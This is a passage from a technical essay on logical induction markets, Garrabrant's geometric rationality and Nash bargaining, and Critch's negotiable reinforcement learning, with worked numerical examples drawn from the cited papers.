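The gap between the price and 1 dollar shrinks by a seventh each day. Budgeter never restrains the third trader, because a claim on a proved sentence is worth 1 dollar in every plausible world. The trader's total profit is only about 37 cents, because the opportunity disappears as the price approaches 1 dollar.

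These prices are exact, but MarketMaker's only have to be approximate. On day 2 any price works if it limits the firm's possible gain to 25 cents, which here means any price between about 21 and 97 cents. Early prices therefore depend partly on which fractions the search tries first.

### Whether one trader dominates

The third trader eventually sets the price of φ even though it has the smallest weight of the three, but it has no influence over sentences without a proof. In the Kelly market, every trader forecasts the same flips, and the one with the lowest KL divergence gradually takes all the wealth. In a logical inductor, a trader can earn money by correcting one kind of mistake without betting on anything else. *Logical Induction* presents this as a main difference from older methods of combining experts, in which each expert has to predict the whole world.

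Strict dominance is impossible. The list of traders includes programs that never trade and keep their budgets forever, so no trader's wealth share can tend to 1. This matters little by itself, since idle traders have no influence. More importantly, traders stop profiting once prices are right, and some trader will eventually profit from any persistent mistake that an efficient program can recognize.

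By day 20, all the traders still to come have a combined starting weight of less than a millionth. If the trader that buys proved sentences were in twentieth place instead of third, it would take about 545,000 days to close half the gap in the price of φ, instead of four or five. But a trader can ask for any number of claims, and this one risks nothing. If it asked for 131,072 times as many, it would move the price as fast from twentieth place as it did from third.

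A late trader cannot compensate in this way when its bets are risky, because Budgeter limits what it can stake. The order of the list can therefore permanently affect the price of a sentence that has neither a proof nor a disproof, but it does not affect the final price of any other sentence.

### Sentences that no proof settles

If φ has neither a proof nor a disproof, the first two traders will keep its price at 63 cents indefinitely, unless other traders intervene. If their order had been reversed, the price would have settled at 47 cents. Nothing the agent could prove would show that either price is wrong. The price is a lasting mixture of the two traders' opinions, in proportions set by their starting weights.

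The limiting price of an undecidable sentence φ is provably never 0 or 1. Suppose the price fell toward 0. A trader with 1 dollar could buy one claim on φ at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than the dollar. There would always be a plausible world in which φ is true and every claim pays a dollar, so the trader would exploit the market, which cannot happen in a logical inductor. So traders who reject φ cannot drive its price to 0, however rich they are.

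The lower bound is higher for simpler sentences. If a sentence has no disproof, its limiting price is at least C · 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. When κ is 20, this bound is about a millionth of C. The constant C is the same for all sentences but can differ between inductors. The market also gives positive probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if the list is infinite. If a separate coin flip decided whether each axiom was true, the probability that infinitely many were all true would be zero.

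These constraints leave much undetermined. A variant called the universal inductor assigns probabilities to strings of bits, where the bits can stand for sentences. Whatever probabilities you choose for the first thousand bits, some universal inductor ends up as close to them as you like. The post *universal inductors* asks whether the limiting probabilities of two universal inductors must at least stay within a constant factor of each other on every string, however long.

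Averaging the prices of two inductors does not reliably produce a compromise between them, because the average can be exploitable even though neither inductor is. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample in which one inductor uses traders with much more computing time than the other's, so it prices a sequence of difficult sentences almost correctly. Suppose the slower inductor prices all of them near 50 cents. The average is then about 75 cents for the true ones and 25 cents for the false ones. A trader with no insight into the sentences can buy those priced above 50 cents, sell those priced below, and gain about 25 cents each time.

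### Wealth as degree of truth

In popular accounts of this market, successful traders grow rich and so gain power over prices. Some theorists have based a view of science on this idea, treating a trader's wealth as a measure of how true its model of the world is.

The comparison with science has some appeal, because a scientific theory, like a trader, can leave most questions unaddressed. Conservation of energy, for example, does not imply any particular half-life for tritium. Much of science consists of inventing theories that nobody had considered, and new traders likewise keep entering the market, whereas a Bayesian needs all the hypotheses at the start. Scientists also give more credit for predictions than for explanations of known facts. The market takes this to an extreme, because a trader earns nothing from what happened before it entered.

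Proponents of this reading acknowledge that wealth, unlike truth, is rivalrous. If ten slightly different versions of a mostly true theory split its money equally, each is still mostly true but has only a tenth of the wealth. Similarly, adding an identical copy of the trader that buys proved sentences in fourth place, before the proof of φ, reduces the profit of each from 37 cents to 24, although their rule is as sound as before. Traders also profit by disagreeing with the market, so one who is right about a single thing it has mispriced can earn more than one who is right about almost everything it already prices correctly.

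A more technical objection is that the algorithm only caps the traders' losses and doesn't distribute wealth according to merit. On this view, the budgets are arbitrary because TradingFirm works with any list of traders.

The definitions in *Logical Induction* support parts of both descriptions. The multiplier 2^(−k−b) never changes, so success never raises a trader's weight, but losses lower it. Once a trader has lost 3 dollars in some plausible world, Budgeter stops the trader's copies with budgets of 1, 2 and 3 dollars, and the remaining copies have an eighth of the original weight. Each further dollar of loss halves the weight again but never brings it to zero, whereas in another design, the bounded rational inductive agent, traders without money drop out.

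Gains affect a trader's bets less directly. They add to its money in the worlds where it made them, which allows larger bets there and helps cover later losses. But Budgeter can only shrink trades, so a trader that always tries to buy one claim will keep buying one, however much it has earned. A trader will bet more as it gets richer only if its own strategy stakes a fraction of its wealth, as a Kelly bettor's does.

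The popular picture is therefore true of some traders but not of the algorithm. The objection is right that any order of traders yields a logical inductor, but the order still affects what the agent believes. Wealth is a poor measure of truth on either description. A trader's place in the list limits how much it can earn, and its actual earnings depend on which mistakes other traders have left for it to correct.

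### Holding a price from inside the market

In the original model, proofs come from outside the market. A 2025 variant treats them as another kind of trading. In this variant, every good is priced between 0 and 1 dollar, and all the money in the economy adds up to 1 dollar. Anyone who sells a claim they don't own must set aside a full dollar in case it pays out.

Suppose Alice has 70 cents to spend on a good G and Bob has 30 cents to bet against it. At a price of 70 cents, Alice can buy exactly one claim. Bob sells one and has to set aside a dollar, which he covers with the 70 cents he receives and his own 30. If the price later drops to 50 cents, Alice has lost 20 cents and Bob has gained 20.

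A rich enough trader can hold the price of a claim at 70 cents by taking the other side of everyone else's orders. If the others all sell, each claim ties up 30 cents of their money and 70 cents of the rich trader's, so the rich trader needs 70 percent of the total wealth. If they all buy, 30 percent is enough. Against sellers, holding the price at 99 cents takes 99 percent of the wealth, and holding it at exactly 1 dollar, as a proof does, takes all of it. A proof therefore affects prices like a trader with unlimited wealth who insists that the sentence is true.

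From inside the market, a price that reflects a fact the agent has learned looks the same as a price that a very rich trader is holding in place. The difference appears only if the deductive process later settles the sentence, when a trader who has held it at the wrong price loses money. If no proof ever comes, the trader can keep the price where it is indefinitely, at no loss.

### The five-and-ten problem

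An agent's own choices can also keep a price from being tested. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that can take either 5 dollars or 10. Its utility is the amount it takes divided by ten, so 0.5 or 1. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility if it takes 5 and if it takes 10, and it takes 5 only when the estimate for 5 is higher. Garrabrant argues that with some logical inductors, the agent does not learn to take 10.

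The problem comes from how the market forms conditional probabilities. The probability that the agent gets utility 1 if it takes ten is the price of "it takes ten and gets utility 1" divided by the price of "it takes ten". If the agent always takes five, both sentences are false every day and both prices tend to zero, but the criterion does not constrain their ratio. If the first price is 0.02 cents and the second is 0.1 cents, the conditional probability is 20 percent. If the market assigns the remaining probability to a utility of zero, the expected utility of taking ten is 0.2. This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes five.

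A trader can keep the ratio at this level by selling one claim on "it takes ten and gets utility 1" and buying a fifth of a claim on "it takes ten". At these prices, the sale pays for the purchase. If the agent takes five, both claims are worthless, so the trader loses nothing. If the agent took ten, the trader would owe a dollar and collect 20 cents. The trader's forecast is badly wrong, but it causes the agent to avoid taking ten, the one action that would reveal the error. Traders who know better could bet the other way, but they would never collect either, so the outcome depends on who can stake more, and a pessimist near the top of the list can win.

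A commenter on Garrabrant's post noted that the agent has to actually take ten now and then, and that it would not help if the market merely expected this. If the agent took ten at random on one day in a hundred, the pessimist would lose 80 cents on each of those days, and a budget of 100 dollars would last about 12,500 days.

Under a 2026 proposal, the example is instead evidence that the order of the traders contains a latent preference. On this view, the agent simply prefers five, and the utility function that ranks ten higher describes it poorly. A different order of traders would produce an agent that prefers ten. The proposal would explain how an agent can have stable preferences without an explicit utility function, and how agents that are equally good at forecasting can differ in character.

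This interpretation fits the agent's behavior as long as the agent keeps taking five, but it counts any untested fear as a preference. Taking five serves no goal of the pessimistic trader and earns it nothing. The two accounts also differ on what would happen if someone forced the agent to take ten repeatedly. An agent that really preferred five would go back to it afterwards, whereas this agent would switch to ten once the pessimist had lost enough money.

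## Garrabrant's geometric rationality

The traders in a logical inductor compete over forecasts, and the design has no separate place for goals. Garrabrant later proposed a way of combining parts of an agent that covers both forecasts and goals. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) uses the title phrase for a group of methods that multiply where standard decision theory adds. They include Kelly betting, Nash bargaining (a rule for reaching agreements), and arguably Bayes' rule.

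### The geometric expectation

An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. The geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G[f] = Π f(x)^p(x).

If n values are equally likely, this is the nth root of their product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln G[f] = Σ p(x) ln f(x).

The right-hand side is the expected logarithm. Since a larger number has a larger logarithm, any choice that maximizes the expected logarithm also maximizes the geometric expectation. The Kelly rule therefore maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth. Garrabrant prefers this description because the result is in dollars, whereas it is hard to say what a log dollar is.

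If the bettor has 100 dollars and the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the Kelly bet leaves 120 dollars after heads and 80 after tails. The ordinary expectation is 104 dollars and the geometric expectation is 120^0.6 · 80^0.4, or about 102. Staking everything on heads raises the ordinary expectation to 120 dollars, but the geometric expectation falls to zero because one of its factors is zero.

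### Bargaining over goals

Nash bargaining applies the same operation to parties instead of outcomes. Each party measures its utility relative to what it would get without an agreement, which counts as zero. The parties choose the plan with the highest product of utilities. In the weighted version, they maximize Π u_i^p_i, where u_i is party i's utility, p_i is its weight, and the weights add to 1. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, considers someone who must choose before learning which party they are, and interprets p_i as their probability of being party i.

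Suppose an agent has a farming subagent with two thirds of the weight and a seafaring subagent with one third, and each one's utility is the fraction of the agent's time that it gets. If farming gets a fraction t, the agent maximizes the weighted geometric mean t^(2/3) · (1 − t)^(1/3), which is highest at t = 2/3, so it divides its time in proportion to the weights. The weighted sum (2/3)t + (1/3)(1 − t) is highest at t = 1, so an agent maximizing that sum would spend all its time farming.

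A sum of utilities also depends on the scale of each utility function, which is arbitrary. In Garrabrant's example, if Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from each cookie, an agent that adds utilities will devote nearly all its resources to cookies. An egalitarian agent, which maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off, will instead favor Oscar the Grouch if his utility never rises above a tiny fraction of a unit. Nash bargaining avoids both problems because it multiplies utilities. Rescaling one party's utility then multiplies the score of every plan by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

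Garrabrant also proved that, for some choice of scales, the Nash bargain maximizes both the weighted sum of utilities and the lowest utility. In the example, these scales give farming a utility of 1.5t and the sea 3(1 − t). The weighted sum is then 1 for every t, so t = 2/3 does as well as any other value. The lower of the two utilities is highest when they are equal, which happens at t = 2/3. Garrabrant narrowed the claim after a reader, Caspar Oesterheld, questioned whether only the Nash bargain has this property. With three or more parties, other plans can have it too, unless the plan must also give everyone the same utility.

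### Where the zero points come from

Nash bargaining needs a zero point for each party, though not a common scale. Suppose the seafaring subagent could count on a fifth of the agent's time without any agreement. Only the remaining four fifths would be open to bargaining, and the subagent's total share would rise from 33 to 47 percent of the time. Two agents with the same goals and weights can therefore divide their time quite differently if their subagents' zero points differ.

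It isn't obvious what a subagent's fallback is, meaning what it would get if negotiations failed, because it can't leave the agent the way a country can walk away from treaty talks. In a 2025 reconstruction of the theory, when there are three or more parties, each one's fallback depends on which of the others would still work together without it. The agent must also discard every plan that leaves any party below its fallback before multiplying the parties' gains, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If two parties each lose 3 units relative to their fallbacks, the product is 9, which is higher than the 4 they would score by each gaining 2.

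Garrabrant mostly applies the method to quantities with a natural zero, such as dollars. A natural zero helps with a single decision, but over time even a stock of dollars can fall below its earlier level, and it is unclear whether that should count as a loss. He acknowledges this gap and ends the series by saying he does not have a complete theory.

### Hypotheses as owners

Garrabrant's case for Kelly betting is also about sharing, here between the bettor's two possible selves. The self who sees heads is 1.5 times as likely to exist as the self who sees tails, so a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to the bettor if it goes to that self. A bettor who maximizes expected wealth therefore stakes all 100 dollars on heads. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* describes this as seizing money from the other self for the greater good. Under the Kelly rule, each self, or each hypothesis about the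 coin, instead owns a share of the money equal to its probability.

When betting has a cost, betting on both sides wastes money, so the two selves can do better by agreeing on one bet. Suppose a winning bet earns a profit of 95 cents per dollar staked. If one self bets its 60 dollars on heads and the other bets its 40 dollars on tails, the bettor ends up with 117 dollars after heads and 78 after tails. If the selves instead bargain with no money as the zero point, they bet about 17.90 dollars on heads, which leaves 117 dollars after heads and 82 after tails.

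The usual argument for the Kelly rule concerns wealth after many bets, so it is weak when only a few remain. The ownership argument applies even to a single bet. Samuelson thought there was no special reason to follow the rule, and this argument provides one, but only for someone who accepts that a merely possible self can own things. A critic can reply that the money belongs to the bettor, who is free to prefer a high average. Garrabrant responds that the self who wins cannot compensate the selves who go broke.

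### Why grouping does not change the bets

As the coin table showed, a bettor who considers two friends equally likely to be right makes the same net bet as the two friends together. The bets match because the stake on heads is the sum Σ w_i p_i, which doesn't depend on how its terms are grouped. Betting everything on the likelier outcome rounds each group's belief to 0 or 1 before adding, so the total depends on the grouping.

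Suppose five traders have 20 dollars each. Two think a coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads, and three think the chance is 40 percent. The first two and one of the others can form a bloc, which pools their money and bets according to their average belief of 60 percent. If all five pool their money instead, their average belief is 52 percent.

| Grouping | Bets if each group backs its favorite | Bets if each group bets in proportion |
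|---|---|---|
| Five separate traders | 40 on heads, 60 on tails | 52 on heads, 48 on tails |
| A bloc of three, and two separate traders | 60 on heads, 40 on tails | 52 on heads, 48 on tails |
| One pool of five | 100 on heads | 52 on heads, 48 on tails |

Under the favorite rule, the two optimists can reverse the overall bet by recruiting one pessimist. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* suggests that much of what people call politics is a fight over where to draw such group boundaries, and proportional betting removes the reason for that fight.

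Goals don't always have this property. According to the 2025 reconstruction, if two groups each strike an internal bargain and then bargain with each other, the result can differ from a single bargain among all their members. This happens because each group subtracts what it could achieve alone before multiplying.

The outcome also depends on how finely a goal is divided among subagents. Garrabrant imagines an agent with two thirds of its weight on saving the world and one third on playing video games. It might be in any of five worlds, and its work on saving the world is twice as effective in the second as in the first, three times as effective in the third, and so on. If one subagent cares about total gaming across all five worlds, the subagents agree to play all the time in the first two worlds and work all the time in the others. If each world has its own gaming subagent with a fifteenth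 of the weight, the agent works 0, 50, 67, 75 and 80 percent of the time in the five worlds respectively. Garrabrant favors this second division because people who want to play games usually want to play them in the world they are actually in.

### Weights on hypotheses and weights on goals

The weight on a hypothesis changes with the evidence. Garrabrant derives Bayes' rule as the result of a bargain among possible worlds, in which each world's utility is its new probability and its bargaining weight is its old one. Suppose three worlds have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and an observation rules out the third. The other two split all the probability 5 to 3, so they get 62.5 and 37.5 percent, as Bayes' rule requires. Repeated observations can give one hypothesis nearly all the weight, just as one Kelly bettor can end up with nearly all the wealth.

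The weight on a goal comes from a judgment about fairness, and the method does not change it when the goal's supporters forecast well. If the seafaring subagent is better at predicting the weather, the agent can adopt its forecasts and still spend two thirds of its time farming. A goal therefore can't take over just because its supporters forecast better. But the mixture lasts only because the agent holds the weights fixed. Garrabrant does not show that competing subagents would arrive at this arrangement or keep to it.

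One reason subagents might combine is that all of them can gain. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines this for subagents that each have a probability distribution over outcomes and value an outcome by the logarithm of the probability they gave it. Combining the distributions by a weighted geometric average can leave every member better off than if its own distribution had determined the outcome. This requires at least three possible outcomes, because with only two, one member's gain is always another's loss. An ordinary average can never benefit everyone, because it is equivalent to picking one member at random and using its distribution.

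The price in a market of Kelly bettors is an arithmetic average of their beliefs, even though each bettor maximizes a geometric expectation of wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the price would be a geometric average if the amount each trader was willing to risk did not depend on its wealth.

### Half-Kelly betting and small transfers

Fixed weights can also be useful for beliefs. Half-Kelly betting, described earlier, in effect transfers money between a trader that follows the bettor's own forecast, or inside view, and one that defers to the market. Suppose each trader has 50 dollars and the inside view is that heads has a 60 percent chance. The inside-view trader then bets 10 dollars on heads at even odds.

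If the coin lands heads, the inside view has 60 dollars and market deference has 50, and the next bet should be 12 dollars. A half-Kelly bettor bets 11, as though each trader had 55, so 5 dollars have in effect passed from the inside view to deference. After tails, 5 dollars pass the other way. If the inside view is correct, most of the transfers will go to deference. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the inside view would have had 88 percent of the money without these transfers, but the bettor still gives it half.

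*Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* defends the subsidy as reasonable for someone who does not fully trust their own ability to update. Beygelzimer and colleagues justify fractional Kelly betting without a subsidy. If a trader has learned from t coin flips and believes the market has learned from t′ others, it should bet t/(t + t′) of the Kelly amount. Betting half the Kelly amount is then correct while the trader and the market have seen equal amounts of evidence.

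Much smaller transfers are enough to prevent extinction. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied forecasters whose relative accuracy changes over time, and proposed a rule now known as fixed share. After each update by Bayes' rule, every trader gives up a fraction a of its wealth share, and all n traders divide the proceeds equally:

w′ = (1 − a)w + a/n.

(In the original version, each trader's contribution goes only to the others, which is equivalent to using a slightly different a.) In *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management*, Liu and Hsieh (2026) use the rule to combine investment strategies that look back over different numbers of days, and note that no strategy's weight can fall below a/n. Setting a to 0 gives Bayes' rule, and setting a to 1 with two traders gives half-Kelly betting.

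In the earlier example of a coin that switches from 60 to 40 percent heads after 1,000 flips, the trader at 0.4 needed about another 1,000 flips to catch up with the trader at 0.6. Under fixed share with a set to 0.01, the 0.4 trader's share never falls below half a percent, and it typically catches up within about 65 flips. Fixed share adds little loss if the coin never changes, since the market's total loss over 1,000 flips exceeds the better trader's by at most about 6 log units.

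Transfers can help even when no single forecaster stands out. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) applies fixed share to forecasts of how many hard drives of each model will fail. In quarterly forecasts, every version with more than a minimal transfer beat the best single forecaster, by 394 to 420 log units. Always following the forecaster with the best record so far did 58 log units worse than the best single forecaster. But keeping all the weights equal gained 402 log units, so nearly all the benefit came from mixing the forecasts rather than from rewarding success.

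Fixed share could protect goals as well, if subagents' weights moved with their success. The value of a small weight depends on how the agent uses it. A subagent that wants to go to sea and has half a percent of the weight might never get there under a weighted sum, but Nash bargaining would give it half a percent of the agent's time, or almost two days a year.

### Geometrically rational preferences

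Garrabrant also gives a formal definition that allows a direct comparison with expected utility theory. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. An agent's preferences are geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution P over utility functions, with values between 0 and 1, such that the agent considers lottery M at least as good as lottery L exactly when

G_{U∼P} E_{O∼M}[U(O)] ≥ G_{U∼P} E_{O∼L}[U(O)].

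Here E is the ordinary expectation over outcomes O, and G is the geometric expectation over utility functions U. Each subagent calculates its expected utility, and the agent multiplies the results. If P assigns probability 1 to a single utility function, this is ordinary expected utility maximization.

A geometrically rational agent can prefer a lottery to every outcome in it, which an expected utility maximizer never does. If Alice and Bob both want a hat, giving it to either one scores zero because the other gets zero utility. Tossing a coin for it gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and scores 0.5. This result depends on taking the arithmetic mean over outcomes and the geometric mean over people. If the agent also took the geometric mean over outcomes, each person's chance of getting nothing would reduce the coin toss's score to zero.

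Such preferences violate independence, the axiom that mixing the same third prospect into two others does not reverse their order. Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, treated as one agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so with only these options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of getting a job offer in California, which he would like best and Alice likes about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if the offer comes and otherwise to Atlanta, since Bob already does well in most possible futures.

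Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit the story. Bob's are 0.2 for Atlanta, 0.6 for Boston and 1 for California, and Alice's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 in the same order. The couple's score for each place is the square root of the product of their two utilities.

| Plan | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Couple's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.316 |
| Boston | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.424 |
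| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.534 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.525 |

### The money pump and the updateless reply

Agents that violate independence seem easy to exploit. Suppose the offer doesn't come, and someone will let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they prefer Boston and pay. They could have planned on Boston from the start and kept the penny.

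Garrabrant replies that the couple should be updateless, which means following the plan that looked best before they learned how things turned out. They still count the California futures in which Bob would have done well, so they are content with Atlanta and refuse the trade. Garrabrant adds that even if they never discussed the matter before the offer fell through, they should follow the plan they would have made. Being updateless stops the money pump, but it makes the agent path dependent. Two couples with the same tastes, facing the same two cities, will choose differently if only one couple once had a good chance of moving to California.

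A related objection comes from work on ex-ante prioritarianism, the view that one should give extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low. Nash bargaining does this too. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two choices an agent will face. After heads, it can give Alice and Bob 1 unit each, or give Alice 1.7 and Bob 0.5. After tails, the options are the same with the names reversed. The equal option has the higher product (1 against 0.85), so an agent that maximizes the product after the toss always chooses it, and each person gets 1. If the agent always chose the unequal option, each person would expect 1.1 before the toss, so its individually fair choices make both worse off in expectation.

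An updateless agent avoids this by committing to the unequal options in advance. Critics of ex-ante prioritarianism answer that the agent must later knowingly favor the better-off person, and that no past moment is a natural point from which to judge fairness. The couple could get different answers by judging from their wedding day, the day before the job interview or the day after it. Subagents could agree on a starting date as part of their bargain, but Garrabrant does not say how they would choose it.

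### Fact-conditional utilities and Harsanyi's theorem

Some critics think the example does not require giving up independence. One proposes a single utility function for the couple that depends on both where they live and whether Bob gets the offer. It could rank California first if he gets the offer and Atlanta first if he does not. An agent with this utility function makes the same choices as the couple and satisfies all the axioms. The critic objects to geometric rationality on the grounds that what an agent cares about should not depend on how likely it thinks things are.

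But the couple's choices do depend on the chance of the offer. With the utilities in the table, Atlanta is the better backup plan only if that chance is above 50 percent. At 10 percent, they would fall back on Boston. The single utility function would therefore have to change with the odds, and one would need to do the bargaining before writing it down.

Other critics appeal to Harsanyi's theorem, by which a group that satisfies the axioms and respects unanimous judgments must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. They conclude that Nash bargaining is a procedure for settling disputes, and that it is misleading to call its results preferences or a new kind of rationality. Garrabrant asks in reply why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not, since a person also has conflicting parts. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Diamond in 1967 and Epstein and Segal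 in 1992 had already objected to Harsanyi's argument by rejecting independence in this setting.

The plan the couple chooses by Nash bargaining also maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Each person's weight is one divided by their expected utility, which gives 1/0.84 for Bob and 1/0.34 for Alice. If they fixed these weights before hearing about the offer, they would be ordinary expected utility maximizers and would still go to Atlanta. Alice's weight is about 2.5 times Bob's, but it would be only twice his if California had never been possible. Garrabrant's weights therefore depend on what the parties could expect when they made their plan, unlike Harsanyi's, which are the same in every situation.

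Fixed weights can make a voluntary merger impossible. In an older example, one AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60 percent turned into staples. If they merge into an agent that maximizes the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal has the better chance of success, even if the odds are 51 to 49. The AI with the less likely goal would get nothing, so it would refuse to merge. A skeptic suggested that the AIs toss a coin first and then build an ordinary maximizer to pursue the winner's goal. This is fair before the toss and satisfies the axioms, but afterward one goal has all the influence.

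### Side payments

One critic argues that if the offer fails, the couple should go to Boston and Bob should more than compensate Alice, which would leave both better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts that if the two can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities and make the transfer afterwards. He chose the example of where to live because it would be difficult to compensate someone fully for such a big decision.

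Bargaining without payments can waste a lot of value. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide a pile of tokens worth far more to Bob. Say there are 100 tokens, and Alice can exchange each for a cent while Bob can exchange each for 10 million dollars. Nash bargaining ignores the scale of their utilities, so it gives them 50 tokens each, worth 50 cents to Alice and 500 million dollars to Bob. If Bob instead takes all the tokens and pays Alice 500 million dollars, he still ends up with 500 million, and she gets 500 million instead of 50 cents. With side payments, when both parties value money linearly and have enough of it, Nash bargaining with equal weights always maximizes the total and splits the gains equally.

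One reader of the post objected that an equal split gives Bob no credit for his much better exchange rate. Another argued that Alice should expect no more than a dollar, the most she could get by cashing in every token herself. The split also depends on the choice of zero points, because Alice's claim to half the money assumes that Bob gets nothing without her consent.

Subagents have no money, but they could trade influence. The seafaring subagent might give up some of its weight in future decisions in return for a voyage this year. Weights would then no longer be fixed, and a subagent that made enough bad trades could end up with almost none.

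## One policy for principals with different beliefs and goals

Garrabrant's bargain keeps the weights on goals fixed, no matter how accurately each goal's supporters forecast. But subagents that disagree about the future may all prefer weights that change, since each expects the changes to favor its own goals. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives how the weights must change so that no alternative remains that all parties would prefer.

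Critch considers two parties, called principals, who build or buy a machine to act for both of them. They might be a couple with a household robot or two countries that share a powerful AI system. The principals have different goals and different beliefs about how the world works. Each knows what the other believes, but neither wants to revise its own beliefs as a result. Before the machine starts, they agree on its policy, a complete plan for what to do after anything it might observe. The same mathematics applies to the subagents of a single agent.

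### Critch's theorem

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, with each principal judging by its own beliefs. Critch lets the machine choose between policies at random before it starts, so if two policies are available, any average of their expected results is available too. Now plot every policy on a graph, with one principal's expected utility on each axis. The points fill a shape without dents, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge. Every point on that edge maximizes a weighted sum

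w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂. Here E₁ is an expectation that uses principal 1's probabilities, and E₂ uses principal 2's.

Each expectation is itself a sum over everything the machine might observe. Let h be one possible history of observations, and let P₁(h) and P₂(h) be the probabilities that the principals gave it, taking the machine's actions into account. The weighted sum is then the total, over all histories, of

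w₁ · P₁(h) · E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂ · P₂(h) · E₂[U₂ | h].

What the machine does after one history doesn't affect the terms for other histories, so the best policy maximizes this expression separately after each history. A principal's influence weight is therefore its initial weight times the probability the principal gave to what the machine has observed.

Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and the machine makes several observations, each of which one principal gave a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The ratio of their influence is 4 to 1 after one observation and 64 to 1 after three. The wealth of Kelly bettors changes in the same way as a result of their betting rule, but the principals choose this change because any other policy would leave some bet that both of them wanted to make.

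In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that they start with equal weights and the robot follows the theorem. If it sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, so it gives her the whole cake, and if it sees green, it gives Bob the whole cake. Each is 90 percent sure of getting the whole cake, so each expects a utility of 27.

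No fixed weights can produce this policy. To give Alice the whole cake after seeing red, the robot would have to weight her utility at least twice as heavily as Bob's. With those weights, it would never give Bob the whole cake after seeing green.

Sharing the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet always produces 30, though neither Alice nor Bob expects to be worse off by betting. An observer who considered red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from the bet instead of 20 from sharing. The case for shifting weights therefore depends on respecting the principals' beliefs even when at least one of them must be badly wrong.

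Critch proves the theorem by imagining a coin toss that settles facts and values together. With probability w₁, the world works as principal 1 believes and principal 1's goal is correct. Otherwise, principal 2 is right about both. A machine that maximizes expected utility without observing the coin toss behaves exactly as the theorem requires. Its priorities shift, but it is as coherent as any other Bayesian, and it doesn't need the updateless commitment that protects Garrabrant's couple from a money pump. Critch adds that if a person's mind worked this way, shifting toward one goal might feel like answering a moral question by observing the world.

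### Why a goal loses influence

Under such a policy, as in a market, farming can lose to the sea because its supporter forecasts badly, not because farming is a worse way to live. But here the supporter agreed to the policy in advance, expecting its own share to grow.

If the subagents share all their beliefs, P₁(h) equals P₂(h) for every history, so the weights never change and the mixture of goals is permanent. Critch obtains Harsanyi's weighted sum as this special case. If the subagents start with different beliefs but learn to make the same predictions, the weights can settle at a lasting ratio, as the wealth of the two learning Bayesians did.

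Talking before the deal can preserve a mixture that betting would have destroyed. Critch notes that if Bob has seen things Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from him. She might even trade some of her initial weight for his information. Once the two agree on the probabilities, neither can win anything from the other by forecasting.

The theorem doesn't determine the initial weights. A machine that serves only principal 1 is Pareto optimal, but principal 2 would never agree to it. Critch therefore leaves for future work how to ensure that each party gets at least as much as it could without an agreement. Nash bargaining faces the same problem of zero points.

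*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) reports a small experiment in FrozenLake, a simulated icy grid on which an agent walks to a goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every step goes where the agent intends. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice sends 20 percent of steps astray. The researchers computed an approximately optimal policy from 331 sample belief states and observed the agent's behavior.

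In a world where steps never go astray, the agent set off toward goal 2 but turned toward goal 1 at the ninth frame, after eight successful steps. Each success multiplies principal 1's relative weight by 1/0.8, so eight successes multiply it by about six. In a world where steps can go astray, the agent's first step did. Principal 1 had assigned this zero probability, so its weight fell permanently to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

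Desai and colleagues also asked when the losing principal would notice that it was losing. At each point along the two paths, they simulated 100 continuations using the loser's own beliefs about the ice. In the world without slips, principal 2 expected a good result until the ninth frame, when its estimate began to fall sharply. It would then have had a strong motive to end the arrangement. Critch and Russell (2017) acknowledge this difficulty in *Servant of Many Masters* and suggest that explicit bets could make contracts more attractive to both sides, provided that the losers still honor them afterwards.

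One NIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer deal that wastes something. The same reviewer pointed out that principals may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Another thought the method discouraged cheating, because a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts well.

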